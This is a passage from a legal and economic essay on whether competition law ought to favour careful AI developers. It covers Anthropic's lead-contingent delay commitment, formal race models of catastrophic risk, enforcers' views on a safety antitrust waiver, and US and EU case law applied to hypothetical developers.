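Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ties delay to having a lead. The commitment covers "highly capable" models, for now defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay development and deployment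 as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic used to commit to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

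Anthropic makes two further promises. If every competitor near the same level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, and will delay if it must. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay. None of the three promises covers the case in which a careless rival is close behind.

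The clause ties a leading developer's caution to its lead, at least on paper. It does not define a "significant" lead in months, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. If open models keep matching the frontier within about six months, as Goldstein and Salib report, the clause may seldom apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under such a promise, any intervention by a competition authority that helped rivals catch up would also release the leader from its duty to wait.

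### More developers, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the most direct economic argument for concentration. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe.

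Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can expect to gain from AGI only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms expect to lose from AGI but race towards it anyway. Dziuda explains why they race anyway in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. A catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

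An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the first developer to reach AGI earns 100 if all goes well, every developer loses 150 if there is a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whoever wins. The winner's expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. Any other developer, including one that never entered, can expect −30. If the developers are evenly matched, each can expect 10 when there are two of them and −14 when there are five. All five would be better off if AGI never came, but nobody drops out, because a developer that did would expect −30. The critical size in this example lies between two developers and three.

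More money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe below the critical size and raises it above that size. The same example helps to explain why. A developer gains from speed to the extent that winning now is better than continuing the race as it stands. Suppose AGI is some years off, so developers value its results at 60 per cent of what they would be worth today, and extra resources bring it close enough to raise that figure to 80 per cent.

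| | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result when AGI arrives | 10 | −14 |
| Value today with AGI further off | 6 | −8.4 |
| Value today with AGI nearer | 8 | −11.2 |
| Gain from winning now with AGI further off | 44 | 58.4 |
| Gain from winning now with AGI nearer | 42 | 61.2 |

With two developers, extra resources make the race itself more valuable, so each has less to gain from hurrying and can give more to safety. With five, extra resources bring an expected loss closer, and winning looks better by comparison. (The example is much simpler than the economists' model, and it holds the chance of disaster fixed, whereas their firms change it through their choices.)

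Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capability. But the same model also supports adding a developer. A cautious public project could make AI development safer directly and encourage private firms to take more care, so the kind of developer that enters can matter as well as the number of firms. The benefits are also conditional, as the economists say only that consolidation and the other policies improve welfare in some environments.

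### Two racing labs against three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar argument. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between customers and capability research, which makes models stronger. A lab that slows down therefore moves computing power from capability research to customers. Slowing down is the safety investment in this model, because it gives safety knowledge time to build up before each more dangerous stage. Each lab keeps its computing power when another joins, unlike the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

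Gan's central quantity is how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. The hazard here is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period. Under a common rule, one that sets the same pace for every lab so as to maximise their joint payoff, a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by at least r. A racing lab demands a cut of at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

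where:

- N is the number of labs;
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent;
- κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and equals 0.075, so that each month's head start multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08;
- π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to own if they avoid catastrophe.

The first term appears because a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the industry's hazard, one Nth of the total, but bears the whole loss from its delay, so it wants N times as much safety in return. The second term is the prize it might lose to rivals. For three labs and a prize share of one half, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent. Their total is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times what the common rule requires. For two labs, the total is 5.0 per cent.

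| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from three labs to two thus lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Gan's formula is for two or more labs, but setting N = 1 leaves only r, the same standard as the common rule. By this arithmetic, a sole developer would go as slowly as the industry would if its labs chose their pace together.

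These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the actual chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgments. Gan also imposes the 50 per cent research share on the racing labs, assumes the prize share, and chooses κ so that three labs race at exactly that speed. The model shows how the outcome changes when an input changes. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

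The benefit of going slowly also depends on what labs learn in the extra months. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration even a common rule would not slow development. The effect of adding labs is also less certain, because Gan's main comparison holds the industry's total hazard fixed, for a given research share, as labs join. If each lab brings its own hazard, competition for the prize puts the most pressure on each lab when there are three, and individual labs may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan computed.

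### How long a lead would need to be

The racing labs in Gan's model are identical, so the model shows the value of having fewer developers but little about the value of one having a long lead. The prize formula can still give a rough estimate of a lead's value, although Gan does not use it this way. With three labs and the prize at its baseline size, a lab level with its rivals has a one-in-three chance of winning, while a lab one year ahead has a 55 per cent chance. As the leading lab's chance grows further, it has less to gain from arriving another month earlier.

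The pressure to go faster falls slowly as the lead grows. By this formula, a lead of ten weeks reduces the competitive gain from an extra month of speed by less than 1 per cent, a lead of six months by about 4 per cent, a year by 16 per cent, and two years by nearly half. But the whole race lasts only 18 months, so a lead long enough to reduce the pressure much would be longer than the race. Leads of the size seen in 2026 would hardly affect how fast a lab wanted to go.

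This is a harsh test of the position, because Gan's labs each choose one pace and keep to it. A real leader could watch its rivals, slowing down while they were far behind and speeding up when they came close, which is roughly what Anthropic's clause describes. Gan notes that the results could change if strategies varied over time or if rivals could observe leads. But in *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know more about one another run greater risks.

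### A leader that slows down alone

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's very slow pace while the other two remain free to choose their own, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that would occur if all three labs had to keep to the slow pace.

Gan's formulas imply that the careful lab would finish about four years after its rivals as a result, and that its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 per cent. Gan overstates this loss in one respect, because the model leaves out revenue earned during the race, and Developer A would still have its hospital customers. Even so, a leader that uses its lead to be careful eventually loses it, and its rivals then determine how fast development proceeds.

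UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab nearly stops, but their response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. At Gan's baseline, the two effects exactly cancel.

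*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe alone is not enough to restrain a leader. Since a catastrophe would strike every competitor alike, whichever of them deploys first, its cost cancels out when they decide on timing. Even the prospect of a very large catastrophe then gives no competitor a reason to wait. In Gan's model the danger does slow labs down, because each month of delay makes the catastrophe less likely. The two differ on whether a leader can make a catastrophe less likely by waiting, and a leader that thinks it cannot has no use for the extra months its lead provides.

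Better safety research also cannot fully replace slowing down. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive cuts the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs' speed is unchanged. But the racing labs speed up because the work has become less dangerous, and the risk ends at 66 per cent.

### When profit rewards haste

So far the position has relied on the number of rivals and the length of the lead. It is harder to defend when it also protects the leader's profits, because a larger prize makes the race more dangerous when everything else is held at Gan's baseline.

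| Prize as a share of final value | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 81.4% |

The reason is the second term in Gan's formula. At a prize share of 0.25, a racing lab will accept delay only if each month cuts the hazard by at least 4.5 per cent. At a share of 0.75, the required cut is 12 per cent. Tolerating monopoly profit gives A a reason to test carefully if buyers reward careful testing, but it also gives every developer, including A and B, a reason to hurry if the profit goes to whoever arrives first.

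In Gan's model, though, each lab also has a business that it keeps if the industry avoids catastrophe, whether or not the lab wins the prize. Raising the value of that business lowers the prize share, and the labs slow down. The premium in Shapiro's model is the same kind of value as this business, because any seller that buyers believe to be careful can earn it. Suppose hospitals pay extra for tested models, and a second careful developer can win the same margin a year later. A's profit then does little to speed up the race. But if A signs the hospitals to long exclusive contracts, the same profit becomes a prize for coming first. So an authority that wanted to reward care without rewarding haste would give much more weight to whether latecomers can still earn the margin than to its size.

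Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. Two firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases first wins a larger market share, which can tempt both to release now even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This race to the bottom is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger and when the firms' technologies resemble each other. If the technologies are alike and one is safe, the other probably is too, which makes an early release look more rewarding.

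In Choi and colleagues' model, competition can also cause too much waiting. If releasing a product reveals whether the technology is safe, each firm may hold back and let the other take the risk, even when releasing together would maximize their joint profit. As the chance that the technology is unsafe increases, the outcome moves from premature release to too much waiting, and then to a range in which nobody would release early anyway. To prevent premature release, Choi and colleagues suggest well-designed liability and reducing first-mover advantages, which is close to the opposite of letting leaders extend their leads.

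### Publishing findings instead of protecting a lead

In Gan's model, labs can reach the common rule's pace without a common rule and without reducing their number. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier, so no lab can get ahead and speed no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's research also makes every lab's models more dangerous, so each takes the whole hazard into account. Together, the labs then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, with a 5.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only the reward for speed were removed and the labs kept separate frontiers, the risk would be about 12 per cent.

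Full and immediate publication is an ideal, as Gan acknowledges. If a lab publishes a few months late, it gets a head start of that length, and if it withholds some research, it again has a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. It is unclear who would pay for the research. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court worried that firms forced to share an advantage will stop investing in it. Publication slows the race in Gan's model by reducing investment in capability research this way, but the same drop in safety research would be a loss. Gan treats publishing safety findings as a separate policy with different effects, so A could share what it learns about capability and still sell its careful testing.

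A common rule avoids these problems, but someone has to impose it or competitors have to agree on it. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan would distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on price or output, but does not claim that exempting those standards from competition law would be harmless.

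### Helping the more careful developer

If leads can make a developer safer, an authority might be tempted to favour whichever developer seems more careful. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied a direct way of doing this, which is to give one competitor cheaper computing power. Leaving A's high margin alone is a much milder favour, but it also gives A more to spend than its rivals have.

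Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, so one that performs three times as well as its only rival wins three times in four. Safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone, but in many versions of the model, better-performing systems are harder to make safe.

The case is strong when one developer receives a large enough subsidy, because the chance of disaster then falls towards zero. Its rivals cannot keep up, so it can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap computing power into safety. This assumes that the developer values performance only as a way to win. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because it increases performance faster than safety while leaving rivals close enough to race.

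Whether to help the more careful developer depends partly on what makes it careful. It may believe that safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. In that case, helping the careful developer is the better choice if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, helping the more careful one often reduces safety. When any developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that helping the careful one is better.

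Alternatively, a developer may be careful because it expects a disaster to cost it more. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it is then often better to help the less careful developer, because the two respond differently to pressure. If the careful developer receives help, the careless one reduces safety to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to make up for the extra danger. If the careless developer receives help, it feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful one sacrifices less safety to catch up than the careless one would have. The result does not hold for all values of the model's inputs, and the economists tested their claims on a computer at many points but did not prove them in general.

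Developer A's advantage could push B to skip twenty weeks of tests instead of ten. A's growing chance of winning may make up for that if only the winner's model can cause a disaster, but it may not if B's model can cause one from second place. An intruder can attack a water company with whichever model is easiest to misuse, so B's market share is a poor guide to the harm its model can do.

### A developer with no rivals

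In the extreme case, one developer has no close competitor. Vipra and Korinek see some benefit in this, since concentration may lead producers to take more account of accidents and malicious use, while competition may push them to release sooner and invest less in safety research. But they conclude that regulators may need to treat such producers like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and access, because customers could no longer put pressure on them by switching to a competitor. If much of the economy relied on a single model, one fault in it could also cause failures in many places at once. Giving one private company so much power also carries wider dangers.

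A sole developer has time to be careful but may not have enough reason to be. Gan's common rule protects only what the labs themselves would lose in a catastrophe. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist chooses the release date that is best for society only if two ratios are equal. The first is the harm that falls on others, divided by the harm for which the firm is liable. The second is the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay, divided by the firm's profit.

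Suppose (again with invented figures, in billions of dollars) that a safe model would bring its developer 3 in profit and its customers 3 in benefit. An unsafe model would do 10 in harm, and the developer would have to pay for 2 of that. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the model is unsafe, the developer can expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 from releasing it today, but society can expect 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4. The developer therefore releases too soon, even with no rival to hurry it. If the law made it liable for 5 instead of 2, it would bear half the harm, matching its half of the benefit. It would then expect a loss of 0.2 and hold the model back.

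## The case for applying the ordinary rules

Making a developer pay for the harm it causes would keep a dangerous model off the market without changing any firm's market position. People who want competition law to treat AI like any other industry would leave dangerous products to safety regulators and the courts, and have competition authorities deal with firms that shut rivals out.

On this view, Developer A needs no safety exception. Since Grinnell, American law has allowed a firm to gain monopoly power by offering a superior product, and a model that hospitals choose because of its testing is a superior product. If A then shuts rivals out of the hospitals, it breaks the law, even if it sincerely believes in its testing. An authority would not exempt A to preserve its incentive to invest in safety, or because a race with fewer developers might be safer.

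### What enforcers said in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety, and several current and former enforcers replied. Their replies concerned cooperation between developers, so they support this position only by extension. But anyone who thinks the law already permits some joint safety work is unlikely to think that one firm's testing needs an exception.

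Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was the most hostile. He said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He thought they wanted barriers to entry that would protect their position, though he said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

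Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish, he promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked for one. The administration was considering whether to update guidance on how far companies may cooperate against cyberattacks.

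Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's post under President Biden, said on a podcast that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to a legal note on Mondaq. He also said that AI firms do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

The same note describes Lina Khan, Biden's FTC chair, as arguing that existing laws are sufficient. She was less categorical in an NPR interview, WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She said that a new technology does not suspend the laws against deception, hacking and defective products, but that Congress should also add more, with bank supervision and mandatory drug testing as models. Most of the laws she listed are not antitrust laws. Her view fits the division of labour well, but it does not support the idea that antitrust law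 can make AI safe.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, came closest to addressing the case of a single firm acting alone. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked without anyone's permission. He is right about the law, since a firm that delays its own model restrains nobody else. Townhall, a conservative opinion site, shares his suspicion of the two companies.

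Sacks also called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly. Six months earlier, another White House official, Ryan Baasch, had counted at least five frontier labs and seen no problem with concentration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). So even people who want to apply the ordinary rules may disagree about whether any developer has the market power those rules require.

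The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts with differing political views. Most rejected a formal exemption for safety agreements, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and did not say how many experts answered, so the answers are better evidence of a range of expert opinion than of a consensus.

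### Why American courts will not weigh safety against competition

The ordinary rules are harder to apply when a firm restricts competition and says that safety required it. In the leading American case, from the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members, who numbered about 69,000, from bidding against one another on price. Its code of ethics prohibited them from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to submit deceptively low bids and then do inferior work, which would endanger the public.

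The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice Stevens reasoned that Congress had already settled the matter in the Sherman Act by judging that competition lowers prices and improves goods and services. He counted safety among those improvements. A court may therefore ask whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, but not whether competition is good for a particular industry. He wrote that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all do serious harm, but that judges cannot protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers".

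The Court accepted that a profession may forbid deception, but thought the Society had gone much too far by treating all competitive bidding as deceptive and dangerous. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably lawfully agree on a common way to report test results, which would help buyers compare models. An agreement that nobody will release a model before a certain date would be much harder to defend.

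The ruling also limits how the race models of Gan or of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can be used in court. Those economists argue that competition itself makes developers careless. That may be true, and it may be a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it is close to the defence that the Court refused to consider from the engineers. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that agencies have no expertise in doing so. The expert also feared that once safety could excuse a restraint, other social goals would be accepted as excuses too.

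Other experts on the panel thought the usual case-by-case analysis could allow for genuine cooperation. Both views are defensible, because a safety measure can improve competition as well as restrict it. The difficulty arises only when the developers' whole defence is that less competition is safer.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from joint testing even when it is clearly beneficial. Uncertainty about where that line falls adds to this fear. Developers also face private lawsuits. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow development (NPR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026). Guidance from the agencies would not bind the court that hears such a case.

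*Professional Engineers* concerned an agreement between competitors. For a single firm with monopoly power, American courts usually follow the steps in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court decision. The plaintiff first shows that the firm's conduct harmed competition. The firm may answer that the conduct also improved its product or otherwise helped competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that this justification is a pretext or that the harm outweighs the benefit. Safety can count as a product improvement. If Developer A blocked a plug-in that leaked patient records, it could say that the block made its model better for hospitals. The argument that hospitals are safer with only one supplier would help it much less.

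### Two European cases on a dominant firm's safety claims

European law lets a dominant firm plead an objective justification for its conduct. Safety is an obvious candidate, but Hilti pleaded it in the classic case and lost. Hilti, a toolmaker based in Liechtenstein, made nail guns for concrete and steel, along with the cartridges that power them and the nails. Two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, sold cheaper nails for Hilti's guns. Hilti hindered them by supplying cartridges to some customers only with its own nails, and by selectively cutting prices for the two companies' customers. The European Commission fined Hilti 6 million ecus, the currency unit that preceded the euro.

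In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), Hilti argued that competitors' nails were dangerous and that it had a duty to the people who used its nail guns. The court now called the General Court noted that Britain had laws against dangerous products and misleading claims, and authorities to enforce them. Hilti had never asked those authorities to act against the nails. The court held that it was not a dominant firm's role to eliminate, on its own initiative, products that it considered "rightly or wrongly" to be dangerous or inferior, so Hilti would have lost even if it had been right about the nails.

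In the Android Auto judgment, *Alphabet and Others v AGCM* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice took a more generous view of security. Android Auto puts a phone's apps on a car's dashboard screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel X asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points. Google refused, citing security and the effort of building a new template, the standard design that lets a given type of app run on the screen. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

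Google lost on the main legal issue. It had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own, so refusing access could be an abuse even though JuicePass could survive without it. But the Court accepted that a dominant firm may refuse if access would itself compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use, or would be impossible for other technical reasons. Where no such reason exists, the firm must build the template within a reasonable time, and may ask for an appropriate payment.

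Google had more scope than Hilti to defend its conduct because its defence concerned the security of its own platform. Hilti was trying to control which nails people bought, which was a matter for public authorities, whereas only Google could decide how to build Android Auto safely. A real danger to the platform therefore justifies refusing access. The firm also gets time to do the development work, which matters in AI because investing in safety often means delay.

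The defence still requires evidence. Google released a template for charging apps in 2020, which suggests that the problem was time and effort. American enforcers also doubt such claims. Gail Slater, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that monopolists may use privacy concerns as a pretext for withholding data and refusing interoperability (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*).

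Suppose Developer A became dominant in models for hospitals, and Developer B asked to connect a scheduling tool to A's system. Under the Android Auto judgment, A could refuse if the connection would let an intruder read patient records, but not merely because B had skipped tests on another product. If three months of engineering would make the connection safe, A would have to do the work and could charge B a fair amount for it.

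### Benefits to people outside the market

Suppose A restricts competition among AI suppliers, and this makes households safer from an intruder who might cut off their water supply. A court would have to decide whether the households' safety can make up for the harm to A's customers. Neither European case directly involved people in the households' position.

American merger law does not let wider benefits justify a substantial loss of competition. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court blocked a merger between the city's second- and third-largest commercial banks, which would have given them at least 30 per cent of the business in Philadelphia and its surrounding counties. The banks argued that a larger bank could compete with New York's for big loans and would bring business to Philadelphia. The Court held that more competition in one market does not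 excuse less in another, and that social and economic benefits cannot save a merger that substantially lessens competition. It thought Congress should decide whether such a trade was worth making.

Outside merger law the rule is less settled. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, the Supreme Court weighed benefits to sports fans against harm to the athletes, but only because the athletes had not objected to the comparison. Even a generous reading would not help A much, because fans are at least customers in a related market, while households that never buy an AI model are not part of any market at issue.

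The rule would matter if A tried to buy a careful rival on the grounds that a longer lead would give it more time for testing. An American court would consider how the purchase affected hospitals' choice of supplier and would give no separate weight to the households' safety. When A tests its own models, however, it restrains nobody and has nothing to justify, so it can do as much as it likes to protect outsiders.

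The EU has gone further, mainly for agreements on sustainability. Around 1999, manufacturers with over 90 per cent of European washing-machine sales agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. The agreement removed some cheap machines from the shops, but the Commission approved it in its CECED decision. Most buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from lower emissions was more than seven times the extra purchase cost, and considered this enough to justify the agreement even if individual buyers had gained nothing.

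The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors are stricter. Benefits to society count only if the customers in the affected market belong to the group that benefits or largely overlap with it, and those customers' share of the benefits must make up for the harm they suffer. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, so their share counts, but people who buy clothes in Europe gain little when cotton growers elsewhere use less water and fewer chemicals.

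The guidelines do not discuss safety in these terms, but if the test were applied to it, the result would depend on who uses the product. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers of household AI assistants agree to ten more weeks of testing. The agreement costs their customers €10 million and prevents €40 million of expected damage, spread evenly across all households. If half of all households are customers, their share of the benefit is €20 million and the agreement passes this part of the test. If only a tenth are customers, their share is €4 million and the agreement fails, even though society as a whole gains just as much.

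Austria has relaxed the condition for agreements that contribute substantially to a sustainable or climate-neutral economy, but that law covers the environment, not safety in general. In *Post Danmark* (2012), the Court of Justice set a similar test for a dominant firm acting alone, whose efficiency gains must offset the harm to competition and consumers in the affected markets. Developer A therefore has a somewhat better chance in Europe than in the United States of getting credit for protecting outsiders, but it would have to show that its own customers were among those protected.

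### Breaking the rules to get ahead

Developer B has the opposite problem, since a competitor might claim that B's lead is unlawful because B broke safety rules to get it. Philadelphia taxi companies made a similar claim when they sued Uber for attempted monopolisation. The city required a taxi to have a medallion, a costly permit in limited supply, and to comply with rules on vehicles and drivers. Uber started carrying passengers there in 2014 without medallions. Drivers left the taxi companies, and the medallions lost most of their value.

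In *Philadelphia Taxi Association v. Uber Technologies* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by taxi companies against Uber. The court found that the companies had not adequately alleged anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise, or a dangerous probability that Uber would succeed, all of which they needed to show. Uber may well have gained an advantage by ignoring taxi regulations, but passengers got lower prices and more cars, and rivals such as Lyft could still enter the market. The taxi companies lost money because competition increased, and antitrust law does not compensate that kind of loss.

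This reasoning protects B if it skips the ten weeks of tests. Hospitals and banks get a new model sooner, and A can still sell its own. The comparison with Uber is imperfect because the medallion system itself limited competition, which safety tests are not meant to do. Passengers could also see Uber's price and waiting time, whereas a hospital can't see that a test was skipped. The plaintiff must still show how the conduct restricted rivals, even if the rules do more to protect safety.

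Conduct that is unlawful for other reasons can also break antitrust law if it is aimed at rivals' ability to compete. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), the dominant maker of moist snuff removed a competitor's display racks from shops and threw them away, and the jury's award came to $1.05 billion after the usual tripling of damages. A would have a similar claim if B hacked its servers to delay A's release, but B doesn't interfere with anyone by skipping its own tests.

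European competition law can give more weight to whether a firm has broken other rules, but only if the firm is dominant. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop requiring German users to let it combine their account data with data from other websites and apps. The authority relied heavily on EU data-protection law, which other agencies enforce. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that a competition authority had no power to apply that law.

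The Court of Justice disagreed in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so an authority that ignored data-protection law would miss something relevant. A breach of that law can be a "vital clue" that a dominant firm is not competing on the merits, but the authority must still look at all the circumstances and establish an abuse. It must also consult the data-protection regulator where necessary and may not contradict the regulator's existing decisions on the same conduct.

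If B became dominant and broke the EU's AI Act, a competition authority could plausibly use the breach in the same way, after consulting the AI regulator. But some of the work that B skipped may have been accepted practice without being a legal duty, and the authority could not use the *Meta* judgment to make it one. Stijn Huijts, of the competition law firm Geradin Partners, argues that the Act's duties on the riskiest general-purpose models generally do not cover internal research models and testing before release.

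### Lying about safety

B's position gets worse if it falsely claims to have finished the tests, because a hospital that believes the claim may choose B over A, which did the work. Khan made the same point about hidden fees in a July 2026 interview with the economist Paul Krugman, *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026). A business that advertises its full price loses customers to one that advertises a low price and adds fees at the end. She was describing consumer protection, and an American plaintiff needs more than this to prove monopolisation.

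American courts distinguish between deception that keeps rivals out and deception that only harms customers. In *Microsoft*, the company misled software developers about its tools for the Java programming language. The developers thought their programs would run on any computer, but the programs would run properly only on Windows. The appeals court held that this deception was exclusionary because it protected Windows from rival systems. By contrast, in *Rambus v. FTC* (2008), the same court held that a lawful monopolist that lies merely to charge higher prices does not exclude anyone by doing so.

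The case most like B's is *Klein v. Meta*, which is about privacy. Facebook users claimed that the company had won its monopoly by misleading people about how much data it collected and how it used the data. They argued that many people would have chosen other social networks had they known the truth, and that those networks would have grown into serious competitors. In January 2022 Judge Lucy Koh allowed this part of the case to go ahead. She ruled that this kind of deception could support a claim of monopolisation if the users proved the facts, but she did not decide whether Facebook had lied.

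The users then had trouble proving their loss. Judge James Donato, who took over the case, excluded their economist's estimate of what Meta would have paid for their data in an honest market, and in 2025 he declined to let them sue as a class. That decision concerned whether they could show a common loss, and it didn't reject Judge Koh's reasoning about deception. But each user's loss is small, so few people have reason to bring such a claim without a class.

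A case about a false safety claim might be easier to prove in one respect, because hospitals pay for AI models and their contracts may record what B promised. A court would then not have to guess the price in an honest market. Causation would still be difficult to prove, because the plaintiff would have to show that hospitals relied on the false claim and that the lost sales weakened A as a competitor. Courts in California and neighbouring states also presume that false advertising has little effect on competition, partly because rivals can usually answer it. That presumption is weaker when the claim is about tests that only B could have run.

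A has a simpler option under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising. It can sue B over a false statement that reduces A's sales, whether or not B has monopoly power. However, A would need an actual statement about B's product, and B's silence about the missing ten weeks would probably not be enough.

In October 2024 the European Commission fined the drug company Teva €462.6 million, partly for misleadingly casting doubt on the safety and effectiveness of an approved drug that competed with its own multiple sclerosis medicine. The decision is relevant to A as well as B. If A is dominant, it may truthfully tell hospitals that B skipped some tests, but it risks a fine if it implies without good evidence that B's model is dangerous.

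### What the FTC can do about a careless developer

The FTC can act against deception without defining a market or proving monopoly power. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive acts, which the agency defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when tests found it was 53 per cent accurate on general content. A claim that B had completed tests it never ran would be similar.

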